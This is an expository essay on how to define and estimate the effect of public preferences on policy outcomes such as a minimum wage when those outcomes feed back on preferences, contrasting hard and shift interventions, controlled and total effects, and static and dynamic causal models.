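# Controlled and total effects of changing preferences when outcomes feed back on preferences

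## What it means to change preferences in a causal model

Governments, markets and recommendation systems produce outcomes that depend partly on what people want. Responsiveness measures that dependence as the change in an outcome per unit change in preferences. It becomes hard to determine when the outcome also changes the preferences. For example, suppose the public in some state wanted a minimum wage of $10 an hour and comes to want $11. How much the legal wage eventually rises depends partly on how people revise what they want after living with the new wage. They may decide that the raise was enough, or get used to the higher wage and ask for more, and the legislature may react to that as well.

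The question has more than one correct answer, because "if the public wanted a dollar more" doesn't specify what happens to the public's wishes afterwards. One analyst might hold the wage the public wants at $11 permanently. Another might raise it to $11 once, then let it change in response to the new actual wage. Both have changed preferences by a dollar, but they will usually get different answers.

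Some of the demand for such a measure comes from work on AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and states by taking over the labour and decisions that now keep those systems dependent on people. To address this, the paper says, "we need to be able to detect and quantify it", and it lists candidate indicators for each system. Any such indicator presupposes a definition of influence, and all three systems also shape what people want.

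### Responsiveness as a slope

The usual definition in political science goes back to Christopher Achen, who proposed in 1977 and 1978 to study representation with a linear regression. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013), in *Representation*, write it in the form

Y = α + βP + ε

where P is the preference of a district (they use the letter X), Y is the policy choice of its representative, and ε collects whatever makes representatives of similar districts behave differently. Responsiveness is the slope β. If β is 0.5, then where the public wants a wage one dollar higher, the wage is on average 50 cents higher.

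A steep slope does not mean that people get what they want. Matsusaka (2025) gives a minimum-wage example in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*. The wage is already $11, citizens want $10, and then they come to want $11. A perfectly responsive government raises the wage to $12, which is still a dollar too high, while a government that does nothing now matches their wishes exactly. Matsusaka's data cover 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum. Each extra percentage point of public support was associated with a 1.08-point higher chance of a yes vote. Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random voting, and the slope was an unreliable guide to which groups of legislators agreed with their districts more often. So responsiveness at best measures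 how far preferences move outcomes.

Even for that purpose, the slope is only a correlation. Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, defines influence as the causal impact of citizens' preferences on politicians' choices, following a tradition that Jack Nagel codified in 1975, and gives two kinds of case in which the correlation misleads. In the first, something else affects both preferences and policy. A foreign threat can make the public want more defence spending and make ministers spend more, even if the ministers ignore public opinion. In the second, policy affects preferences. Across rich democracies, public belief in the government's duty to provide jobs and reduce income gaps goes with high welfare spending, but decades of living in a large welfare state may have produced that belief. The political scientist Benjamin Page includes how much of the link runs in each direction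 in his list of open questions for the field.

The second problem can be severe. Suppose legislators ignore the public entirely, and the wage people want rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar in their state's current wage. If nothing else moved opinion, a regression of wages on preferences across states would give a slope of 2, meaning that where the public wants a dollar more, the wage is two dollars higher. Matsusaka faces a mild version of this problem, since the referendums that reveal preferences came months after the legislators' votes. Matsusaka thinks it unlikely that those votes moved opinion, because few citizens know how their representative voted on such bills, but allows that the referendum campaigns may have.

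The slope β therefore measures influence only if we read it causally, as how much Y would change if something changed P by one unit and left everything else in the equation the same.

### Equations that stand for causes

A structural causal model makes that reading explicit. It is a set of equations, one per variable, and each equation gives the value of its variable from the variable's direct causes and from outside factors. For preferences and the wage the general form is

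P = f(Y, U)

Y = g(P, V)

where U stands for everything outside the model that shapes what people want (rents, news, upbringing) and V for everything else that shapes the wage (the governor's views, the business lobby). These equations have a direction, unlike those of ordinary algebra. From "the wage is half of what people want" a schoolchild may conclude that people want twice the wage, but as a statement about causes the second sentence does not follow from the first. A causal graph shows the directions alone, with an arrow from each direct cause to what it affects. Here one arrow runs from P to Y and another from Y to P, and together they make a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start.

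Most of the theory of causal models excludes loops because equations that refer to each other in a circle may have several solutions or none, and then "what would the wage be?" has no definite answer, as Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) explain in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*. They prove that exactly one solution exists if applying the equations once to any two states of the system always brings those states closer together by at least some fixed factor. They also explain that the equations can be read either as rules that update each variable period by period until nothing changes, or as a description of the resting state of a process in continuous time. On both readings, a solution is an equilibrium, a state in which the variables have stopped adjusting to one another.

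Changing preferences in such a model means altering the equation for P and keeping the equation for Y. There are two standard ways to do this.

A hard intervention, written do(P = p), replaces the old equation for P with P = p. The public now wants $11 whatever happens to the wage, and the arrow from Y to P is gone. A shift intervention keeps the old equation and adds a fixed amount d to it, so that P = f(Y, U) + d. People want d more than they otherwise would at any given wage, but still react to the wage as before. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (2021) distinguishes hard interventions, which modify the graph, from soft ones, which do not and which include shifts. In *SCOUT* (2026), a method for discovering causal graphs that contain loops, the shift appears as a change in the mean of the outside factor, which is equivalent. Saha and colleagues cover both operations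 with a single formula, in which the new equation is a times the old one plus b. Setting a = 1 gives a pure shift, and setting a = 0 gives a hard intervention. In their example, a doctor can put every patient on the same dose of a drug or raise each patient's usual dose by a fixed amount.

When outcomes feed back on preferences, the size of a push to preferences usually differs from the final change in preferences. Suppose a push raises the wage the public wants, P, by one dollar. This changes the actual wage, which then changes P again. The final rise in P is less than a dollar if the higher wage satisfies people, and more than a dollar if it makes them want a still higher one. "Per unit change in preferences" can therefore mean per dollar of push or per dollar of the final rise in P, and a report of responsiveness has to state which.

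### Controlled and total effects

The other distinction is whether a variable affected by the change is left to respond or held fixed. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, which may alter how well the drug works. The total effect measures how much good the drug does when patients take aspirin as they normally would. To decide whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment, a person needs to know the drug's effect at a given aspirin intake, which Pearl calls the controlled direct effect.

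Later preferences are in the position of the aspirin. Split P in two: P₁ is what the public wants before the legislature first acts, P₂ is what it wants after seeing the first result, and Y is the wage at the end. The total effect of a one-dollar rise in P₁ is the change in Y when everything that follows, P₂ included, runs freely. A controlled effect is the change in Y when the analyst changes preferences and holds the later ones at stated values. In Pearl's version the stated value q is the same on both sides of the comparison:

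Y(P₁ = p + 1, P₂ = q) − Y(P₁ = p, P₂ = q)

When P₁ and P₂ are separate variables, a hard intervention on P₁ is enough to get the total effect, because P₂ can still respond. But if a single variable P stands for preferences at all times, do(P = p) fixes later preferences too, so getting the total effect requires a shift instead.

### What "held fixed" can mean

Most definitions of a direct effect are about whether the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different but the variable between them had "remained unchanged". Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, observe that these definitions differ on what "unchanged" means. For preferences, it could mean at least three things, and invented numbers show how much the resulting effects can differ.

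Suppose each extra dollar the public wants at first adds 30 cents to the final wage, and each extra dollar it wants later adds 50 cents. The public wants $10 at first and would still want $10 later. If it instead wants $11 at first, it will want $10.60 later, because the first raise meets part of the demand.

| Later preferences | Later wish if the first wish is $11 | Later wish if the first wish is $10 | Difference in the final wage |
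|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely (total effect) | $10.60 | $10.00 | 60 cents |
| Stay on their old path | $10.00 | $10.00 | 30 cents |
| Stay at the new level | $11.00 | $10.00 | 80 cents |
| Sit at a common chosen value | $10.50 | $10.50 | 30 cents |

The old path describes an enthusiasm that vanishes after one session. The new level describes a lasting change in the public's preferences, which in a model with a single P is the comparison between do(P = 11) and do(P = 10). The new level gives the largest figure because later preferences also differ by a full dollar between these two interventions, which adds 50 cents to the effect. A path-specific effect, by contrast, lets later preferences change but blocks the outcome's influence on them.

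The old path and the common value give the same result here only because the example is linear. Pearl notes that in linear systems it doesn't matter at what level the variable in between is held. In other systems it can matter a great deal. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no effect if the patient's aspirin intake is held at its untreated level of zero, but it works if intake is held at a positive level.

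A legislature can behave the same way. Suppose it raises the wage by a dollar only if the public wants $11 on both occasions, and a public that wants $11 at first still wants it later. The total effect of the public wanting $11 rather than $10 at first is then a dollar. The effect is zero if later preferences stay on their old path or are fixed at $10 whatever the public wants at first, and a dollar if they are fixed at $11. Robins and colleagues give two exact ways of splitting a total effect into a direct and an indirect part, and here the two produce opposite results, though neither is mistaken. The whole dollar is indirect if the direct part is defined as the effect with later preferences at their old values, and direct if it is defined as the effect with later preferences at the values they take after the change.

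The choice also determines what an experiment could show. A researcher who could assign both early and later preferences at random could estimate the effect with later preferences held at a common chosen value. Estimating the effect with later preferences held to their old path is harder, because it requires knowing what a public whose early preferences changed would have wanted later had they not changed, and nobody can observe the same public under both conditions. A researcher can compute this in a model but needs assumptions to estimate it from data.

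### Changing the preferences of an actual public

No one can perform do(P = p) on an electorate. People can persuade it, inform it or change who belongs to it, but each of these may also affect the outcome by a route other than P. Legislators also see an advertising campaign for a higher wage, and it shows them that the cause has money behind it. In the defence example, news of a foreign threat influences ministers directly. A wider franchise changes the average preference of voters, but it also affects whom politicians seeking re-election try to represent, as Bartels and colleagues point out about the growth of the American electorate. This last case is especially awkward because it may alter the equation for Y, which the intervention was meant to leave unchanged.

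Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, treat this as a general problem of matching actions in the world with interventions in a model. To count as an intervention on a cause, an action should presumably change the cause in the intended way without changing how the outcome depends on it. They illustrate the difficulty with a dialogue in which Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is then 1 every time. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one gives the result she predicted, and she says that this confirms her model.

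Her rule for what counts as an intervention guarantees that result. For models without loops, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under the seemingly natural version of the rule, no action could yield data that refute a model which already fits the undisturbed system. Anyone who measures responsiveness can make the same mistake. If a campaign moves the wage by more than the model allows, the analyst can always say that the campaign must have reached the legislature directly, and sometimes that will be true. But the claim needs evidence other than the size of the wage change, such as what legislators saw and when.

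## A two-equation loop between opinion and policy

When a push reaches the wage only through what people want, two equations are enough to show how far the measures differ:

Y = bP + v

P = cY + u

Y is again the legal wage and P the wage the public wants, and v and u are everything else that affects Y and P, respectively. The number b is how many dollars the legislature changes the legal wage by for each extra dollar the public wants. The number c is how many dollars the wage the public wants changes by for each extra dollar of the legal wage.

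Let b be 0.5 throughout, and let c be either −0.5 or +0.5. With c = −0.5, each extra dollar in the actual wage lowers the wage people want by 50 cents, perhaps because they notice higher prices. With c = +0.5, it raises the wage they want by 50 cents, because they get used to the new wage and ask for more. The product bc is the loop gain, the fraction of a change in preferences that feeds back into preferences after the legislature responds once. It is −0.25 when c = −0.5, so the loop damps the change, and +0.25 when c = +0.5, so the loop amplifies it.

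In both cases, suppose the wage is $10 and the public wants $10. That requires v = 5, with u = 15 in the damping case and u = 5 in the amplifying case.

### Deriving the two effects

The hard intervention do(P = 11) deletes the public's equation and leaves Y = 0.5 × 11 + 5, a wage of $10.50. The controlled effect is therefore b, or 50 cents per dollar. The value of c does not affect it, because c appeared only in the deleted equation.

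For the total effect, both equations stay and u rises by a dollar. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

Y = b(cY + u) + v

Y = (bu + v) / (1 − bc)

so a one-unit shift in u changes Y by b/(1 − bc). That is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 in the damping case and 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 in the amplifying case.

| | c = −0.5 | c = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop gain | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wage after do(P = 11) | $10.50 | $10.50 |
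| Wage after a one-dollar shift | $10.40 | $10.67 |
| Wage the public wants after the shift | $10.80 | $11.33 |

Following the push round the loop leads to the same figures. In the damping case the extra dollar first raises the wage by 50 cents. The public then wants 25 cents less than it did after the push, and the legislature takes 12.5 cents back off the wage. That makes the public want a little more again, which adds about 3 cents, and so on. The running total goes 50, 37.5, 40.6, 39.8 and closes in on 40 cents. In the amplifying case every trip adds something, and the total goes 50, 62.5, 65.6, 66.4 towards 66.7. In symbols the sum is

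b + b(bc) + b(bc)² + b(bc)³ + … = b / (1 − bc)

These trips are terms in a sum and have no dates yet.

A total effect measured in one place may therefore not hold in another. Two states whose legislatures react identically have the same controlled effect, but if public opinion reacts differently to a higher wage in each state, their total effects differ. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) gives an example with two agents, each of whom does less of something the more the other does it. When the reaction strength is 0.5, the effect at equilibrium is −0.67, and when it is 0.3, the effect is −0.33. An analyst who deleted the loop to simplify the graph would predict zero in both cases.

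### What "total effect" means in a model with a loop

Readers who look up these terms elsewhere can easily mistake one number for the other. Pearl defines the total effect of X on Y as the response of Y when an external intervention sets X. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, likewise describe "total effect" as the standard name for the effect when an experiment sets one variable and no other. Without loops, this definition leaves everything downstream of X free to respond. In a loop, later preferences are also downstream, but do(P = p) fixes them. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, works through the same two equations and finds that the effect of setting the first variable is the plain coefficient, the same as it would be without the loop.

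So the textbook "total effect of do(P)" is 0.5 here, the same as the controlled effect. Getting 0.4 or 0.67 takes a shift.

An older convention in structural equation modelling includes the return path. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) credits Bollen (1987) and Sobel (1990) with a general formula for total effects, which gives b/(1 − bc) for this loop. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* also calls such a number a "do-effect". That label is defensible if the intervention sets an outside term u in one agent's equation, because a hard intervention on u is the same as a shift of P. Readers therefore need to check which variable the intervention sets, since the name of an effect is not enough to identify it.

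Even do(P = 11) can be ambiguous, because in systems at equilibrium, different interventions that enforce the same value of a variable may have different effects (Mooij 2026, *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*). In the damping case, replacing the public's equation with P = 11 gives a wage of $10.50. A governor who instead replaced the legislature's equation, adjusting the wage until the public wanted $11, would have to cut the wage to $8, because 15 − 0.5 × 8 = 11. Mooij resolves the ambiguity by stating which equation the intervention replaces, along with the variable and its value. Measuring responsiveness requires replacing the public's equation, because the legislature's equation is what is being measured.

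### Loops that do not pass through preferences

Setting P removes only the arrows into P, so any loop that doesn't pass through P keeps running. Suppose the legislature also responds to the cost of living Z, so that Y = 0.5P + 0.4Z + v, and each extra dollar of wage adds 0.5 to Z. If P is set a dollar higher and held there, the wage rises by 50 cents, prices follow, and the legislature raises the wage again. The wage–price loop has a gain of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the effect of do(P) is 0.5/(1 − 0.2), or 0.625. Hyttinen and colleagues derive effects of the same form in a four-variable model, where an experiment sets two variables and the loop between the other two still multiplies the effects. Holding Z fixed too would bring the effect back to 0.5, which they call the direct effect. If P instead responds to the wage with c = −0.5, a one-dollar shift in preferences raises the wage by about 48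 cents.

Beyond two or three variables it is easier to use matrices. Stack the variables in a column x and their outside terms in a column e, and put the direct effect of variable j on variable i in row i, column j of a matrix B. Then

x = Bx + e

x = (I − B)⁻¹e

where I is the identity matrix. For the two-equation loop, with Y first and P second, (I − B)⁻¹ is the matrix with rows (1, b) and (c, 1), divided by 1 − bc. Its second column lists what a unit shift of P does to Y and to P. For a hard intervention on P, the analyst fills P's row of B with zeros before inverting. The trips round the loop correspond to the series I + B + B² + …, in which each power of B adds the paths that are one arrow longer.

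### Per dollar of push and per dollar of final change

The second column also puts numbers on the gap between the push and the final change in preferences. A one-dollar shift changes P by 1/(1 − bc), which is 80 cents in the damping case and $1.33 in the amplifying case. Dividing the change in the wage by the change in P gives

[b / (1 − bc)] ÷ [1 / (1 − bc)] = b

or 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 in one case and 0.67/1.33 = 0.5 in the other. The controlled and total effects therefore differ only in their denominator. A push of $1.25 in the damping case would bring the public's wish to exactly $11 and the wage to exactly $10.50, as do(P = 11) does. So if one study reports a responsiveness of 0.4 and another reports 0.5, both may be right about the same legislature and the same public.

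The same division works in larger linear systems as long as the push enters only P's equation. In the example with prices, it gives 0.625, which is the effect of do(P) with the wage–price loop still running.

It can fail when the legislature's reaction is not linear. Suppose c = +0.5 and the legislature follows its usual rule but never sets the wage above $10.50. A one-dollar push then raises the wage by 50 cents and the wage people want by $1.25, a ratio of 0.4, although do(P = 11) still gives 0.5. The ratio is the controlled effect per dollar of moving P from $10 to $11.25, rather than to $11. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij and Heskes, 2013) deals with this problem in proteins that regulate each other in immune cells. An intervention can move a protein's inputs to a steeper or flatter part of the same curve, so the paper's method allows the slopes to differ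 between experimental conditions.

The ratio also depends on when it is measured. Immediately after the push, the public wants a dollar more but the wage has not moved, so a researcher who measured then would get a ratio of zero.

Both measures are biased if a push to public opinion also affects the legislature directly. Suppose that in the damping case a campaign adds a dollar to u and, by frightening a few legislators, 20 cents to v. The wage rises by 56 cents, and the wage the public wants rises by 72 cents. The ratio of the first increase to the second is 0.78 instead of the true 0.5, and the apparent total effect is 0.56 instead of 0.4.

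### What a regression picks up

Suppose a researcher has data on many states that share the same b and c, and that u and v vary independently from state to state with equal variance. The slope from a regression of the wage on preferences is the covariance of P and Y divided by the variance of P. From the solutions for Y and P, this works out at

(b + c) / (1 + c²)

In the damping case the slope is zero. Even with unlimited data, the researcher would find no association between what people want and what they get, although a permanent extra dollar of demand raises the wage by 50 cents. In the amplifying case the slope is 0.8, larger than both the controlled effect of 0.5 and the total effect of 0.67.

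The reason is that states differ in both u and v. Differences in u change preferences first and the wage follows, so they place states along a line with slope b. Differences in v change the wage first and preferences follow, so wages plotted against preferences have slope 1/c, which is −2 in the damping case. The regression gives a weighted average of the two slopes. When u and v have equal variances, the weights are proportional to 1 and c², so the result is (0.5 − 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 0. The regression would correctly give b if states differed only in u, but it would give 1/c if they differed only in v, which is why the slope could be 2 even when legislators ignored the public entirely.

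Economists call this simultaneity bias. Ni explains that it arises because, in a loop, the outside term in an equation is correlated with the variable on the equation's right-hand side. Here the covariance of P and v is c/(1 − bc) times the variance of v. Whatever makes a legislature unusually generous also changes what its public wants, so a regression can't separate their effects on policy.

Controlling for other variables does not solve this. Garcez Vicente, van Seeventer and Salehkaleybar (2026), in *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, prove that one method for choosing control variables still works when those variables affect each other in loops, as income, lifestyle and health do. But they assume that the outcome affects nothing else in the model, and in the wage example the outcome affects preferences.

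### Using an outside cause of preferences

The bias disappears if the researcher can isolate changes that start on the public's side. Suppose a television series about low-paid work airs in some states and not in others, for reasons unrelated to politics, and no legislator watches it. The series enters only the public's equation, so it acts as a shift. If the wage ends up 20 cents higher in the states that aired it than in the others, and the wage the public wants ends up 40 cents higher, then b is 20/40 = 0.5. The series is an instrument, an outside cause that affects the outcome only through the variable of interest. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Evaluation of the Causal Effect of Control Plans*, credit earlier work by Duncan and Berry with recommending two-stage least squares, the regression version of this calculation, for models with loops.

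The total effect also depends on the size of the original push. If surveys taken before any legislature reacted showed that the series made people want 50 cents more, the total effect is 20/50 = 0.4. Without such a survey, the researcher needs c. One way to find it is to compute Y − bP for each state, which recovers v. If v is independent of u, it can serve as an instrument for estimating the public's reaction to the wage. If something unmeasured affects both u and v, this method fails, and the researcher needs a separate outside cause of the wage. According to Ni, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) show that when the outside terms are correlated, one known instrument for each variable in the loop is enough to find all the coefficients.

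A researcher may be able to estimate b and c even without knowing what shifted which variable. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) requires only data from at least three settings, such as three periods, in which outside shifts of varying strength affect the variables. With the correct b and c, the covariance between Y − bP and P − cY is the same in every setting, provided that the shifts to preferences and to the wage are uncorrelated and that b and c stay constant. Comparing two settings gives one equation in the two unknowns, and a third setting gives the second equation.

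One false solution remains, because each equation can be rearranged to put the other variable on its left. In the damping case, rearranging gives b = −2 and c = 2, which fit the data equally well but have a loop gain of −4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that every loop gain has an absolute value below 1. The requirement that shifts be uncorrelated is probably harder to meet in politics, where a recession or a scandal affects voters and legislators at the same time.

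### When the equations have no solution, or several

The total effect, b/(1 − bc), grows without limit as the loop gain approaches 1. With b = 0.5, the controlled effect of a dollar is 50 cents whatever the value of c, but the total effect is $5 at c = 1.8 and $50 at c = 1.98. At c = 2 the loop gain is exactly 1, and substituting one equation into the other gives Y = Y + 0.5u + v. No wage satisfies this unless 0.5u + v is zero, in which case every wage does.

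Above 1, the formula works again but gives strange answers. At c = 3 it yields −1, as though the public would lower the wage by a dollar by wanting it a dollar higher. Yet each pass around the loop raises the wage further, by 50 cents, then 75 cents, then $1.13, and so on without end. An equilibrium exists, but the system moves away from it after any disturbance. Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider such equilibria "arguably of little practical interest".

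Ni explains that the equations have a unique solution whenever bc differs from 1, but step-by-step adjustment reaches that solution only if bc lies between −1 and 1. If both sides adjust continuously, they reach it whenever bc is below 1, so even a very strong damping loop settles. One cannot tell from data collected at equilibrium which kind of adjustment took place.

An estimated gain beyond these limits does not prove that the real system is unstable, either. Hyttinen and colleagues construct a stable system of three variables in which the first affects the second directly, with a coefficient of −0.7, and indirectly through the third, with a coefficient of −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. A researcher who didn't observe the third variable would combine these into a single effect of −1.34. The second variable affects the first with a coefficient of 0.9, so the apparent loop gain is about −1.2.

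Nonlinear equations can fail in other ways. Suppose a legislature sets the wage at $11 if the public wants at least $11, and at $10 otherwise. Before any push, $10 is the only solution in both of the cases above. Suppose preferences then rise by a dollar in the damping case. If the wage is $10, the public wants $11 and the legislature must raise the wage to $11. If the wage is $11, the public wants $10.50 and the legislature must return it to $10, so there is no equilibrium. In the amplifying case, a push of 75 cents gives two equilibria. At a wage of $10 the public wants $10.75, so the wage stays at $10. At a wage of $11 it wants $11.25, so the wage stays at $11. The equations do not determine a total effect in either case, though do(P = 11) still gives a wage of $11.

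More generally, a model with a unique solution may lose it after an intervention, as Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) warn in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) introduces a class of "simple" models that avoids this problem for hard interventions. A model is simple if, for any subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution given the values of the others. The linear loop is simple whenever bc is not 1.

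Some interventions also create feedback. Kuroki and Cai study plans that set a cause according to the current outcome, such as P = x + aY. For example, an advocacy group might control what the public wants by advertising more as the wage falls. The effect of x on the wage is then b/(1 − ab), where the group's reaction a replaces the public's reaction c, and the system is stable only if ab is less than 1 in absolute value. If b = 0.5, a group that shifts P by more than two dollars for each dollar change in the wage would destabilise a previously stable loop.

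### What would have happened in one particular state

Besides the general effect of a change, we can ask a counterfactual question about one state: given its actual wage and preferences, what would its wage have been if people had wanted a higher one? To answer this, we need the state's values of u and v, and we solve the model again with those values unchanged.

If a state in the damping case has a wage of $12 and its public wants $9, the two equations imply v = 7.5 and u = 15. A one-dollar shift would have raised the wage to $12.40, and because the model is linear, the 40-cent increase is the same for every state. The hard intervention do(P = 11) would have raised the wage to $13. It adds a dollar here but only 50 cents in the state where the public wanted $10, because it moves preferences by $2 here and by $1 there.

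Saha and colleagues establish when such questions have a definite answer. They use a twin model, which consists of two copies of the system that share outside factors, and apply the intervention to one copy. They assume that the equations are a contraction with a shrinking factor κ below 1, the condition under which a loop has exactly one solution. They prove that such a model is simple, and that its twin remains simple as long as the multiplier a in their formula for interventions is at most 1 in size, which covers hard interventions and shifts. The twin also remains simple under a series of such interventions, because the series is equivalent to a single one. If a is larger than 1, the proof works only when a times κ is below 1.

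Their example is a loop between household consumption and income, in which each unit of income adds 0.5 to consumption and each unit of consumption adds 0.4 to income. A reform multiplies the whole income equation by 0.8 and then pays everyone a supplement of 1. Average income rises from 1.13 to 2.05 and average consumption from 1.56 to 2.02. The gains differ between individual households. A household with consumption of 1.5 and income of 1 would have gained 0.95, reaching an income of 1.95. With the same consumption and an income of 2, it would have gained only 0.71, because the reform also reduces the contribution of the outside factors that made its income higher.

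The contraction condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the wage model, κ is the larger of |b| and |c|, so both cases pass with κ = 0.5. With c = 1.5 the model fails the test, though its loop gain is 0.75 and it has a unique, stable solution. Measuring preferences in different units would fix this, because it changes b and c but not their product. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the condition must hold over the whole range of possible states, and that many realistic feedback systems may violate it in places. The legislature that moves only at $11 violates it at its threshold, where a one-cent increase in the wage the public wants raises the actual wage by a dollar.

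## The same loop followed over time

The static loop gives the wage after everyone has finished reacting. Legislatures can take years to react, and an election may come long before they finish. To follow the wage on the way, let p(t) be how far the wage the public wants in year t lies above $10, and y(t) how far the legal wage lies above $10, both in dollars:

p(t) = 0.5p(t−1) + a·y(t−1) + u(t)

y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + 0.25p(t−1)

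Half of any departure from $10 carries over to the next year, both for the wage the public wants and for the actual wage. The legislature adds 25 cents to the wage for each extra dollar the public wanted the year before. In the equation for what the public wants, a measures how the public reacts to last year's wage, and u(t) is everything else that moves opinion in year t.

Apart from u(t), the right-hand sides contain only last year's values. Arrows run from this year's wish to next year's wage, and from that wage to the wish of the year after. No arrow runs backwards in time, so the graph no longer contains a cycle. For any value of a, the equations produce exactly one path from each starting point, though that path may or may not settle.

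If it does, p and y stop changing, and the equations become

y = 0.5y + 0.25p, so y = 0.5p

p = 0.5p + ay + u, so p = 2ay + 2u

This is the static loop with b = 0.5 and c = 2a. Setting a = −0.25 gives the damping case, and a = +0.25 gives the amplifying case. When a = 0, the public ignores the wage. Because half of each year's wish carries over, a push of 50 cents every year corresponds to a one-dollar shift in the static model.

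### A moment, a lasting push and a fixed wish

With dates in the model, "the public wants a dollar more" can mean at least three things. People may want a dollar more in year 0 only, with the equations determining what they want after that. A lasting influence may add 50 cents to u every year from year 0 on. Or p may stay at 1 forever, regardless of the wage. The table shows how many cents each change adds to the legal wage.

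| Change in preferences | a | Year 1 | Year 4 | Year 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar, once | −0.25 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| One dollar, once | 0 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| One dollar, once | +0.25 | 25 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 50 cents every year | −0.25 | 13 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 cents every year | 0 | 13 | 41 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 cents every year | +0.25 | 13 | 43 | 62 | 67 |
| Held a dollar higher | any | 25 | 47 | 50 | 50 |

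In the long run, the lasting push has the same total effects as in the static model, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.67, and the fixed wish gives the same controlled effect of 0.5, which again does not depend on *a*. The one-off change has no counterpart in the static model. Its effect is also a total effect, because later preferences are not held fixed, but it is zero in the long run. A report of a total effect therefore has to state how long the push lasted.

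The value of a does not affect the wage in the first two years, because the public first reacts to the new wage in year 2 and that reaction does not reach the legislature until year 3. A researcher who tracked only wages and stopped after two years could not tell whether the public tires of raises or gets used to them.

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, make the same distinction between a one-off change and a lasting push. In their example, a treatment removes about 60 percent of a tumour on day 10. The tumour then follows its untreated course ten days late and reaches the same final size. Measurements on day 15 would show a large effect, but measurements taken late enough would show none. To change the final size, a treatment has to alter the law of growth, for instance by lowering the volume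 that the body can sustain. They propose that an intervention has no effect on the dynamics if the path after it could also have occurred without it, from another starting point or date. The one-off dollar meets that definition, but the lasting push does not, because no starting point would keep the undisturbed wage 40 cents higher for ever.

A temporary change can have a lasting effect if a system has more than one equilibrium, as Steele and colleagues also note. In the amplifying case, the legislature that pays $11 only when the public wants at least $11 had two equilibria after a push of 75 cents. If the wage is still $10 and enthusiasm briefly raises the wage the public wants by another 25 cents, the public wants $11 and the legislature pays it. The wage then stays at $11 after the enthusiasm fades.

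### Impulse and cumulative responses

Economists use the term "impulse response" for the path a variable follows after a one-off change. In the damping case, the wage's response to one extra dollar of demand is 0, 25, 25, 17, 9, 4 and 1 cents in years 0 to 6. It then dips slightly below zero and gradually approaches zero.

*Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series* (2026) explains that, by convention, researchers intervene on the outside shock, here u(0), rather than on the variable, and divide the result by the shock's immediate effect on that variable. An impulse response is therefore the effect per dollar of immediate change in the variable, and later preferences can still change.

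Analysts can also fix a variable for some years and then release it. *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) compares two histories in which one variable takes different values up to a chosen date, while all other variables, including the outcome, take the same values. After that date, the system runs freely with the same shocks in both histories. In the wage model, this comparison gives the impulse response again, however long the analyst fixes preferences. The legislature looks back only one year, so if the wage has been the same in both histories, only the difference in preferences in the last year before release can still matter.

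The cumulative response is the sum of an impulse response. In the damping case it is 80 cents, equivalent to a wage 80 cents higher for one year. It is $1 without feedback and $1.33 in the amplifying case. These totals are twice the long-run effects of the lasting push, because a lasting push of 50 cents is a series of one-off pushes of 50 cents, one a year, and the wage in any year reflects what remains of all the pushes so far.

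The controlled effect can also be calculated from the cumulative responses. Over the years, the one-off dollar adds a total of $1.60 to what the public wants in the damping case and $2.67 in the amplifying case. Dividing the wage totals by these amounts gives 0.5 in both cases. The ratio for a single year can be far from 0.5, as in year 2 of the damping case, when it is 1.33.

### How the horizon can reverse a ranking

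Suppose another state has a slower legislature, with y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + 0.05p(t−1), and a public that gets used to raises, with a = +0.25. Its controlled effect is also 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. After four years of the lasting push, its wage has risen by 14 cents, compared with 38 cents in the state with the faster legislature and the damping public. After ten years, the increases are 32 and 40 cents. The slower state overtakes the faster one in year 14, and its increase eventually levels off at 67 cents, while the faster state's stays at 40. The two states' ranking after one four-year term is therefore the reverse of their ranking after a generation.

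The problem remains even when preferences are held fixed. If the desired wage is held a dollar higher, both wages eventually rise by 50 cents, but after four years the wage has risen by 17 cents under the slower legislature and 47 cents under the faster one.

The long run is also sometimes the wrong horizon. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) imagines a government that fixes the number of births per year indefinitely. After about 110 years, if nothing else changed, the population would contain the same number of people at every age. But the government would care about the workforce and the pension system in the decades before that, and its successors would probably have changed the policy by then. The same problem arises with a wage if it takes 14 years to see which state is more responsive.

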